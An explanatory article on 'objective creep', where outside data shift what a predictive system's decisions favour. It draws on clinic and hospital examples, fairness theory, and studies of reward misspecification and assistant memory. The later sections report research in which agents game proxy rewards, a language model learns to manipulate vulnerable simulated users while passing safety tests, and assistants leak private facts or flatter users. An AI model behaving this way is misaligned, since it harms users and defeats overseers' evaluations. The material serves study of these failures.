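# Objective creep: how AI systems change what they optimise when given data from other domains

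## What objective creep is

Objective creep occurs when an AI system is given data from another domain and its decisions start to favour something different, without anyone having decided on the change, while its measured performance improves. Examples of such data include travel records used in benefits checks and credit histories used to price insurance. The concern is that the system can serve its purpose less well even though it scores better.

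A hypothetical clinic wants more of its patients to keep their appointments. It trains a model on old appointment records to predict who will miss a visit, and each week staff call the 100 patients with the highest scores. Without a call, 40 of them would miss their visit. Of these, 30 would forget it and 10 could not leave work or pay the fare. Calls prevent 60% of the misses caused by forgetting and 10% of the others, so they save 19 visits a week. The clinic then adds consumer credit data to the model. Now 50 of the 100 patients it ranks highest would miss their visit without a call, but 40 of those are short of money and only 10 are forgetful, so the same number of calls saves only 10 visits.

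The clinic's *stated goal*, meaning what the people responsible for the system say it is for, is to get more patients to attend. Their *measured objective*, the number they train the system on or judge it by, is the share of flagged patients who would miss a visit. The *effective objective* is what the system's decisions favour, which can be found by looking at whom it selects. It selected mostly forgetful patients before the purchase and mostly poor ones afterwards. The credit records are *outside data* because they come from a domain other than the one where the system makes decisions.

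In machine learning, a *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The clinic's label records that a patient missed a visit, but not why. A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for another, by design or because the two are correlated. The clinic used "will miss a visit" as a proxy for "will attend if somebody calls", and the credit data made it a worse proxy.

Hospitals have used real predictors of this kind. NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) describes Deep Medical's software, which uses weather, traffic and jobs data, gives evening and weekend slots to people who cannot easily take time off, and makes back-up bookings for slots likely to go empty. Missed appointments fell by 30% in a six-month pilot in Essex. Sheffield Children's hospital trust used a different tool. It texted an offer of support to families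 with at least a 50% predicted chance of missing a visit and offered funded transport at 85%. Over 13 weeks it arranged taxis, bus tickets or parking for 152 families. NHS England gave no comparison of either tool with and without its outside data, so the results do not show what those data contributed. Sheffield's approach does show that how useful a score is depends heavily on what the hospital does with it. If the invented clinic had offered bus fares instead of telephone calls, its new list might well have been the better one.

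### The four-part test

A case counts as objective creep only if four things are true of it:

1. Outside data entered the system.
2. The measured objective improved.
3. The system's decisions came to follow something other than the stated goal.
4. Nobody decided on that change.

The clinic meets all four. Somebody there decided to buy the credit data, but nobody decided that the clinic should direct its telephone calls to patients whom calls rarely help.

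"Objective creep" is not an established term, and few documented cases meet all four parts, partly because the evidence is hard to get. Showing that the score improved and that the decisions shifted requires running the same system with and without the outside data, which usually only its owner can do. Outsiders can sometimes use a *natural experiment* instead, a study that uses an outside event, such as a new law, to compare otherwise similar cases with and without a change. It is even harder to show that nobody decided on the shift, because that takes internal records or testimony, and the lack of a written decision is weak evidence that none was made.

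The distinction between goal, number and behaviour is older than the term "objective creep". In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the simplified objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). These correspond closely to the stated goal, the measured objective and the effective objective. The stated goal and the ideal specification match least closely, because what people say a system is for can differ from what they want from it. For example, a clinic may talk about attendance but care mainly about full slots. Rudner and Toner consider any gap between the levels, however it arose, whereas objective creep covers only a gap that opens or widens when the system is given data from other domains.

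### Function creep, ordinary bias and open decisions

Objective creep is related to the established concept of *function creep*, the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes beyond its original one. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. In other words, the change is one of kind but looks like more of the same, so people should have the chance to argue about it.

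In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine medical researchers training a model to detect depression from the speech of volunteer patients. If somebody later uses that model for something else, that is a clear example of function creep. The clinic's predictor, by contrast, is used the same way after the purchase as before. It still predicts missed visits, and staff still telephone the people on the list, but the kind of patient on the list has changed. The credit records did undergo function creep, because lenders compiled them to judge borrowers and they ended up being used to rank patients. If Koops's "proper activity" were stretched to include whom a system selects, objective creep would be a kind of function creep. The separate name is still useful, because a reviewer who checks only whether a system has acquired new uses would pass the clinic's model.

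Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because developers build them to be repurposed, and that calling it an exception implies a control over systems that nobody has. His main case is a partnership between the World Food Programme and the data analytics firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retaliation because American agencies *might* obtain aid data, although Palantir had no access to personal data and no algorithm had changed. The case is good evidence that a merely possible use can put people at risk, but weak evidence for a claim about every algorithmic system. How often objective creep occurs has to be determined case by case. Kornweitz's second objection is stronger. He points out that calling something a deviation means accepting somebody's account of the proper purpose, usually that of whoever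 runs the system. The four-part test does rely on the operator's account, but only to measure change against the stated goal, and using the test doesn't imply that the goal was a good one.

Ordinary bias can look just like the clinic's new list, but it has a different source. Amazon once built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. As Rudner and Toner recount, the model learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This was harmful, but it wasn't objective creep, because the hiring tool used only hiring records and no data from another domain. Kornweitz describes another well-known case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that scored patients' health risks by using the cost of their care as a stand-in for their need. Less money was spent on Black patients, so they received lower scores than white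 patients who were equally sick. On Kornweitz's description, the fault lay in the original choice of label, so this wasn't objective creep either.

Objective creep also differs from a change of goal made openly. If the clinic's board decides to use the scores for double-booking instead of for helping patients attend, critics know about the decision and can oppose it. Koops made a similar distinction between function creep and innovation. According to the summary of his talk on Tilburg University's *TILT seminar* page, function creep is a problem partly because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative".

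*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a Swedish act of the early 1970s that allowed preventive surveillance of a handful of suspected terrorists whom Sweden could not deport. The act's drafters said plainly that it broke with established safeguards. When the government widened preventive surveillance in 2007, it cited the act as proof that the new powers were nothing unusual. The 2007 expansion fits Koops's definition well, but the test for objective creep would exclude it because the government chose to expand its powers, even though it defended that choice with a misleading history.

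### How outside data arrive

The simplest route is for people to add a dataset. FICO, the American credit-scoring firm, sold doctors and health insurers a score from 0 to 500 for how reliably a patient would take prescribed medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs predict medication adherence with patient scores*, the firm calculated the score from public data such as home ownership and job status, and patients at 200 or below might need reminder calls. Researchers at Penn State College of Medicine predicted missed and cancelled visits from clinical, socioeconomic and environmental data, using more than 1.1 million appointments at 15 clinics, as Medical Economics (2025) reported. These examples show how ordinary the practice is, though neither is evidence of objective creep. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies often look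 for ways to reuse their existing data for prediction, advertising or customer profiling.

Software can also choose which data to add. Many organisations keep tables from unrelated sources in one large store, a *data lake*, and researchers have automated the search through it. *Retrieve, Merge, Predict* (Cappuzzo, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps: find tables that share a column with the original table, merge their contents, and train a model on the result. In the clinic's case, the shared column might be a postcode, so any table with postcodes becomes a candidate, whether it holds bus timetables or court judgments for debt. *DIADA* (2026), a paper on composing datasets from data lakes, notes that the usual search methods check whether two tables can be combined, but not whether their columns form a meaningful relation. Feature selection then keeps the columns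 that best predict the target, and no step compares them with the stated goal unless somebody adds a check.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which gathers anecdotes of AI systems exploiting flaws in their training environments, claims more broadly that optimisation pressure "does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task". In one example, simulated agents used a bug in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes. These anecdotes do not show that data lakes produce objective creep, but a system that joins tables is similar in that it uses whatever raises its score unless somebody has ruled it out.

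The newest sources of objective creep are agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence, and personal assistants that remember their users. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, has published a report on the risks of agents, which Data Protection Report summarises in *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). In its privacy chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that more capable agents may seek out new personal information without a person's knowledge, or re-purpose information collected for another reason. They may also infer sensitive facts, such as a health condition, that the task does not require. Most of these warnings are forecasts rather than reports of past incidents. The ICO tells organisations not to give an agent access to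 information merely because it might be useful one day, though some of the people it consulted replied that an agent without enough data and tools can do very little. Assistants have a corresponding problem called *cross-domain leakage*, in which stored facts from an unrelated part of the user's life influence an answer. For example, a remark about debts in March might affect advice about a medical appointment in June.

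The route affects how easy the last part of the test is to apply. If a dataset was purchased, there is a contract, and someone can ask the buyer what the data was for. An automated search leaves at most a log of the columns it kept, and an agent may consult a source that no person approved, just once in the middle of a task.

### Contextual integrity and purpose limitation

Long before agents, people objected to data turning up in the wrong place, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the objection a theory. *Contextual integrity* holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense does not mean secrecy. A patient tells a doctor intimate things and loses no privacy by it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters and insists that all five matter.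 The clinic's purchase looks like this:

| Parameter | Credit record in lending | Same record at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject: whom the information is about | A borrower | The same person, now a patient |
| Sender | A lender | A data broker |
| Recipient | Another lender | A clinic |
| Information type | Repayment history | Repayment history |
| Transmission principle: the condition on which it flows | The borrower applies for a loan and agrees to a check | The broker sells it, and the patient hears nothing |

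Only the information type has stayed the same. A glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context*, gives three possible results of comparing a flow with the norms: the flow conforms, and the analysis stops; it breaches a norm; or no norm covers it, which they call a lacuna. The clinic's purchase breaches the norms of lending and arguably falls into a lacuna in medicine, where few patients have formed a view on clinics buying credit files.

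Neither result shows that the practice is wrong. Nissenbaum's theory favours settled norms by default but allows a new flow of information to override them after an evaluation of the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She argues, for example, that patients who fear their medical details will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away. The same reasoning counts against the clinic, whose goal was attendance, because a patient who learns that it looks up debts may not book at all.

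The theory covers only part of objective creep, because it is a way of judging data flows, and objective creep happens after the data arrive. Patients might freely consent to share their credit files, and the list could still fill up with people a phone call does not help. Weather records raise no privacy question because they are not about any person, but they too could shift a model's choices. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter, for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She also argues that norms for raw data need not cover what an analyst infers from the data. Shoppers may accept that the retailer Target knows what they buy and still be shocked that it can work out who is pregnant. By the same argument, permission to see a patient's repayment history does not automatically include permission to use it for a prediction about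 that patient.

*Purpose limitation* is the legal principle that an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for. In the European Union, it is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has its own legal tests for compatibility, but a clinic could pass them and still telephone the wrong patients.

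## Why a score can improve while its target moves

The clinic's label combined forgetting and being short of money, and the credit data improved the model's accuracy by making the second easier to predict.

People want B, but they have records of A, so they train a model on A. If A is made up of B and something else, the model can get better at predicting A by getting better at predicting the other part. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues, with examples from health care, that this can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that it is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. For example, the algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need predicted how much care people would use equally reliably for Black and white patients, but its predictions were biased as predictions of health (Mullainathan, 2021,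 slides for the talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*). An auditor who checked only how accurately it predicted use of care would have missed this bias.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most, and trains a model to predict what each patient will cost. An invented formula keeps the arithmetic simple:

cost = need + access to care

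Access means how easily a patient can get treatment, for instance through good insurance or a job that allows time off. Need and access are independent and each has a variance of 4, so cost has a variance of 8. The hospital's clinical data explain half the variance of need, so need splits into a known part and an unknown part, each with a variance of 2.

With clinical data alone, the best prediction of cost is the known part of need, plus a constant. Its R², the share of the variance in cost that it explains, is 2/8 = 0.25. The correlation between the score and need is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 2/√(2 × 4) = 0.71.

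The hospital then buys outside data that reveal access exactly. The best prediction of cost is now the sum of access and the known part of need. This sum has a variance of 6, so R² triples to 6/8 = 0.75. Access is unrelated to need, so the score's covariance with need is still 2. But the score now varies more, so its correlation with need drops to 2/√(6 × 4) = 0.41.

If the hospital had instead bought data on the unknown part of need, the score would match need perfectly, but R² would be only 4/8 = 0.50. The table adds two cases calculated the same way.

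| Data used to predict cost | R² for cost | Correlation of score with need |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Clinical data + all of access | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Clinical data + half the variance of access | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clinical data + the rest of need | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Clinical data + all of access + the rest of need | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Buying the full access data raises R² more than any other single purchase, but it also lowers the correlation with need the most. Data on half of access and data on the rest of need give the same R², even though the access data lower the correlation with need to 0.50 and the need data raise it to 1. Even a perfect prediction of cost tracks need no better than the clinical data alone.

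The change also affects who gets the extra care. Suppose need and access are both normally distributed and the hospital enrols the 10% of patients with the highest scores. With clinical data alone, the enrolled patients average 2.5 units above the mean in need and have average access. Once the model also has the access data, they average only 1.4 units above the mean in need but 2.9 above it in access, so the programme now mostly enrols people who already get care easily.

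The label partly measured access to care from the start. This did little harm at first because nothing in the clinical data predicted access, so it acted as random noise. A system can use a flawed label for years with little harm, until somebody adds data that make the flaw predictable.

### When an extra variable hurts

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out the general condition. Their target is the common advice to give a model all the data available, on the reasoning that useful data will help and the model will ignore the rest. They prove the following for mean squared error:

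change in error on the true outcome = fall in error on the label − 2 × covariance of the new score with the true outcome

The covariance here is the average covariance among people who look the same on the old data. In the hospital's case, access data reduce the error on cost by 4, from 6 to 2. The covariance is zero, so the error on need rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Data on the rest of need reduce the error on cost by only 2, but the covariance is also 2, so the error on need changes by 2 − (2 × 2) = −2, which brings it to zero.

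Squared error is a stricter standard than some programmes require. When the score includes all of access and all of need, its squared error on need is 4, twice the error with clinical data alone. Its correlation with need is still 0.71, so a hospital that only ranks patients would be no worse off.

Adding a variable to a model can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Courts in the United States use risk scores that are meant to reflect future crime but are built from arrest records, and arrests depend both on what people do and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. If two people have the same arrest record and neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will still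 rate that person as the higher risk, and that person is in fact more likely to be arrested. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, when the score depends linearly on the added variable, leaving the variable out improves prediction of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The same holds if its correlation with the true outcome is zero, as with access in the worked example.

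Researchers cannot calculate an input's correlation with an outcome that nobody has recorded. The researchers had real data on later arrests for 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but they had to simulate the later crimes. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people. It made predictions worse when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The theorem is sound, but whether it counts against a given dataset depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with that dataset. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to show which inputs help.

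### The value of information

Designers often have no such sample, but they may know roughly what causes what. A *causal influence diagram* shows this as points joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one thing affects another. One point is the decision and another is the *utility*, the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the decision-maker observes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict how systems trained to maximise an objective will behave.

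A variable has *value of information* if observing it lets a decision-maker reach a strictly higher expected utility than the best they could reach without it. For the hospital's model, utility is how accurately it predicts cost. Access data cut the squared error by 4 and data on the rest of need cut it by 2, so the access data are worth twice as much. An automated search of a data lake that ranked tables by how much they improve accuracy would pick the access data first.

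The diagram can show whether a variable could have any value at all, without any numbers. The variable must not be something the decision itself affects. It can then have value if and only if an open path connects it to a utility that the decision influences, taking account of everything else the decision-maker observes. Two rules determine whether a path is open:

- A path that runs through an observed variable is closed, because that variable already carries the information.
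- Where two arrows on the path meet at a common effect, the path is closed *unless* the decision-maker observes that effect or something it causes.

In the hospital's diagram, need affects the clinical data, need and access both affect cost, and accuracy depends on the cost and the prediction. The path from access through cost to accuracy is open because nobody can observe a patient's future cost when making the prediction. Access can therefore have value for the measured objective. If the utility is instead accuracy on need, the stated goal, the only path from access to accuracy runs through cost, which is a common effect of access and need. Because cost is unobserved, this path is closed and access has no value. A designer could work this out from the diagram before buying any data.

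Whether access data help predict need can depend on the model's other inputs. Suppose the hospital also has each patient's past spending, which depends on both need and access. Among patients who spent the same amount, need and access are correlated, so access data become useful for predicting need. A patient who spent little despite easy access is probably healthy, while one who spent the same with poor access is probably sicker. Adding access data can therefore improve a model trained on need, even if it makes a model trained on cost worse at predicting need.

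Everitt and colleagues make clear that the method requires someone to know the causal relationships, and that the diagram does not measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram also describes optimal decisions, which a trained model only approximates. The method is best used to find datasets that deserve a closer look, and it cannot show that a deployed system has changed its effective objective.

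### Why deleting a variable may fail

Deleting the access data doesn't solve the problem if the remaining inputs predict access. Suppose the hospital still has postcodes, home ownership and job status, which together explain 80% of the variance in access and are unrelated to need. A model trained on cost can rebuild most of the deleted variable from them. Its R² falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and its correlation with need rises only from 0.41 to 0.44. Much the same could happen to a lender that is legally banned from using a variable, whether or not it wanted to keep the information.

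Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which in turn affects the student's education and later grades. The model gets no data on race, but race still influences its predictions through the high school. Removing the high school as an input ends that influence. But it also gives race a value of information it didn't have when the school was an input, so any later dataset that correlates with race can improve the score and bring the influence back. If a system regularly takes in new outside data, somebody has to check for this each time.

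A list of a system's inputs does not show what the system uses them for. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical universities that use the same inputs, including the department each applicant has chosen. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other covertly wants to admit fewer women, and uses the department as a clue to gender.

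*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) proposes changing the objective so that inferring the unwanted variable doesn't improve a model's results. In its example, an employer values each hire at quality of work times hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so a model that maximises this value can do better by guessing from age and gender who will take leave. The paper replaces hours worked with the difference between a person's hours and the average for people with the same leave status. Once the quality of work is known, information about leave then no longer helps to maximise the value.

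The hospital could do something similar by subtracting from each past patient's cost the average cost of patients with equal access. In the worked example, this leaves need plus a constant. A model trained on that label with clinical data alone makes predictions that have a correlation of 0.71 with need, and adding access data would not make them more accurate. The hospital would still have to obtain access data, but only to correct the label, not to score patients. The correction is exact only because need and access are independent in this example. If people with poor access also tend to be sicker, as seems likely, subtracting the average removes part of their need too. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of which differences between people should count to knowledge of the field and ethical judgment, and offer no formula for it.

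### The case for more data

Leaving data out can also distort decisions. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, considers a lender that wants to know who will repay. When the data are incomplete, the best available scores bunch around each group's average. In Reich's model, a person's expected score is

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability to repay

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. Take two applicants whose true ability is 3, from groups with averages of 1 and 2. If γ is 0.5 for both groups, their expected scores are 2 and 2.5, so the applicant from the lower group is more likely to be refused a loan that they would have repaid. If the lender collects better data on the lower group and raises its γ to 0.75, both applicants can expect 2.5.

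Reich tested the problem on data from an American census survey, using people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The model had no data on education, but among people who did pay, it was less likely to class those with less education as creditworthy. Under the remedy Reich calls "affirmative information", the lender gathers more data about applicants from the disadvantaged group instead of lowering the standard for them. Some of those data could well come from outside lending.

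*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can add a disparity that its labels lack. In its invented hiring test, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass. Most of the men studied maths and most of the women studied statistics, so the pass rates for men and women differ by about one percentage point. A model that must predict pass or fail scores best by passing every maths graduate and failing every statistics graduate, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points. A model that predicts probabilities under squared error keeps the gap at about one point. In other cases, squared error can still create an incentive to widen the gap in the labels, but the paper proves that giving the model the sensitive attribute, such as sex, always removes that incentive.

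Both arguments depend on what the label measures. Reich's lender wants to predict repayment and has records of it, whereas the hospital wants to predict need but has records of cost. Accurately reproducing the disparities in the hospital's labels would therefore be no achievement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make a similar distinction. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, more data will generally improve predictions of both. Predictions of the true outcome can get worse when the new data also predicts how the label differs from that outcome.

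Real datasets will often reveal some of the unknown need and some of the variance in access, and whether the correlation with need rises or falls depends on the proportions. If the data the hospital buys reveals half of the unknown need and a quarter of the variance in access, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.75. If it reveals half of the unknown need and all of the variance in access, the correlation falls to 0.57. R² rises in both cases, but more in the second, harmful case.

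### When prediction is not enough

An accurate label of an important outcome can still be the wrong one for a decision. The clinic's records of missed visits may have been flawless, but it needed to know whose attendance a telephone call would change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that many policy decisions do not depend on such questions of cause and effect. Somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs a forecast, whereas somebody paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who also worked on that paper, warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that algorithms can magnify existing errors in human judgment as a result.

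In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply that hardly any real decisions are like the umbrella decision. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They raise seven objections, including that good predictions may not lead to good decisions and that it is hard to measure what people care about. They illustrate these objections with a fictional state that grants driving licences according to predicted accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy, and the applicant's neighbourhood and wealth turn out to be strong predictors of risk.

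Wang and colleagues picked eight particularly consequential systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and found full or partial evidence for every objection in each system. We can't tell from those eight how common the faults are among less consequential systems, and the researchers did not test whether adding outside data makes the faults worse. Their conclusion that such systems are illegitimate unless shown otherwise also depends on how good the alternatives are, since human judgment is noisy and simple rules can be crude. Their proposal that developers should have to justify a system before using it is easier to accept, because developers are usually best placed to produce the evidence.

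### Where the label comes from

A hospital that wants to find its neediest patients could try to measure need. Mullainathan asks why the people behind the health-cost algorithm chose cost instead, and observes that health care often treats use of care and health as the same thing. Convenience also affects the choice of target. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what a model should predict. Most of the time, they had to build a target out of whatever data they already had and adjust it until it seemed good enough, rather than define the concept first and then collect data to measure it, as textbooks recommend.

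The data scientists weighed five criteria: validity (whether the target captures the concept), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. When a target failed on one of them, they sometimes swapped it for another, and some abandoned projects when no target worked. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often data scientists choose predictability over validity. The researchers also credit this improvised approach with solutions that top-down planning would have missed. But predictability is a risky criterion when outside data are available. Suppose the hospital in the worked example does have a measure of need for some past patients. With clinical data alone, need is more predictable than cost, with an R² of 0.50 compared with 0.25. After the hospital buys the access data, the R² for need is still 0.50, but the R² for cost rises to 0.75. A team that chose its target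 by predictability would now switch from need to cost.

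## Laboratory experiments with outside information

Laboratory researchers can avoid the hospital's problem, where nobody has measured the goal, because they invent the goal themselves. They choose the outcome they want and the number they train a system on, control what information the system receives, and measure how the outcome and the number change.

### Systems trained on rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. A *proxy reward* stands in for what the designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents on the proxies, then scored the agents on a *true reward* they had never received. In five of the nine cases, the true reward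 fell as the agents became more capable.

In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged their car onto a busy motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. The motorway traffic then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car was stuck.

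Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network, but in one experiment they varied the quality of the agent's information. The agent set social distancing rules for a simulated population and saw test results but not the true number of infections. Its proxy reward covered infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also counted political cost. More random testing gave the agent a clearer view of the epidemic, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. Better information can therefore fail to help, but this result does not pass the first two parts of the test for objective creep, because the extra information came from the domain where the agent was making decisions and the proxy reward did not improve.

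A designer could not have relied on the correlation between proxy and true rewards to catch these problems. The two were positively correlated in three of the four cases the researchers checked, and agents could still exploit the difference between them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains how this can happen by splitting a reward into a part that tracks what people would accept and a spurious part, much as the hospital's costs combined need and access. In its example, training on the reward makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward had looked like a good predictor of them.

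Information about people can also let a system treat some of them differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn approval from simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but some, called "gameable" in the paper, rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Each conversation began with background on the user, which for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

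Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the two groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility, so the model did not need to be told that anyone was gullible. On standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training, so the tests did not reveal the change. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in this setting, but it made models look safer on the tests.

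The measured objective improved, but the advice stopped serving some users, even though nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people. It is less clear that outside data caused the shift. A user's character is relevant to a conversation about their problems, so it barely counts as outside data. The main experiment also varied how many users were gameable, not whether the model knew anything about them. Williams and colleagues do point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. By the same reasoning, an assistant that remembers facts from the rest of a user's life would be better able to exploit that user, but this is an extrapolation from their results.

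### Assistants with memory

Several popular assistants now store facts about their users, and many add a list of them as text to the start of each new conversation. If a user once mentioned being vegetarian, the assistant can suggest suitable recipes months later. The same list may include a divorce and a failed exam, and the model receives all of it when the user asks about knee pain.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models handle such lists. It counts cross-domain leakage only when the stored facts are irrelevant to answering the question correctly, so using a helpful fact from another domain is not a failure. A language model did most of the judging of relevance. It rated each response from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as a failure. Six human annotators compared eight of the models, and their ranking agreed closely with the automated one.

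The median failure rate was 53% on 200 leakage samples that the researchers selected to provoke failure, so it does not show how often assistants leak in ordinary use. One language model wrote questions and lists of memories, and an automated search kept developing the ones that made three other models fail most clearly. The researchers then tested the best candidates on three more models and had people check every sample for realism.

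The scoring also raised the failure rate, because each model answered every question three times and failed the question if any of the three responses failed. If the three responses to a question are independent, a failure rate of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of individual responses failed.

A model could avoid leakage by ignoring its memories, so the benchmark also has 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using them. A model failed one of these questions if it missed any relevant memory, and it had only one try, so the two columns below are not on the same scale.

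| Model | Failed on leakage | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it also made poor use of helpful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both sets, so a model can be helpful without leaking. Across the 18 models, the rates of leaking and of failing to use helpful memories were only weakly correlated.

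When the researchers randomly swapped the lists of memories between questions, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Most failures therefore depended on the combination of a particular memory and a particular question. Often a broad theme linked the two, and in other cases the model assumed that somebody else in the question shared the user's traits. Leakage was worst when memories of education influenced answers about health.

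These results show outside data changing what an assistant does, which covers the first and third parts of the test. They leave the second part open, because the benchmark does not measure whether the same memories improved a metric the developer cares about, such as user ratings. In a further 200 samples, stored beliefs led models to wrongly agree with the user, with a median failure rate of 97.8%. This kind of agreement might improve ratings, because simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues rewarded it, and real users may too.

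### What assistants pass on to others

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to test which facts about a user AI assistants include when they write to other people on the user's behalf. The researchers invented 10 people with about 147 facts each, and asked models to write messages for them, such as a loan application or a request to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message from the viewpoints of people with high, moderate and low concern for privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three viewpoints agreed.

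In one message, a model told a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. In another, a model told a financial aid office about a change in the user's blood pressure medicine. The benchmark's violation rate is the share of sensitive facts that a model revealed at least once where it should not have, across five tries at every task. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% and had a violation rate of 69.1%.

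GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it had five tries at each task. The rate is cumulative, so 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of its messages leaked something. For example, a fact with a 1% chance of appearing in any one message has a 33% chance of appearing in at least one of 40. The measure is useful to someone who wants to know whether a secret will ever get out, but it is a poor guide to how reliable a single message is.

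The experiment closest to the hospital's data purchase used five of the invented people. The researchers kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, but the messages included no more of the necessary facts. This was not objective creep, because the extra data made the assistant less discreet without improving its measured performance. A developer who measured both discretion and performance would have a good reason to fix the problem.

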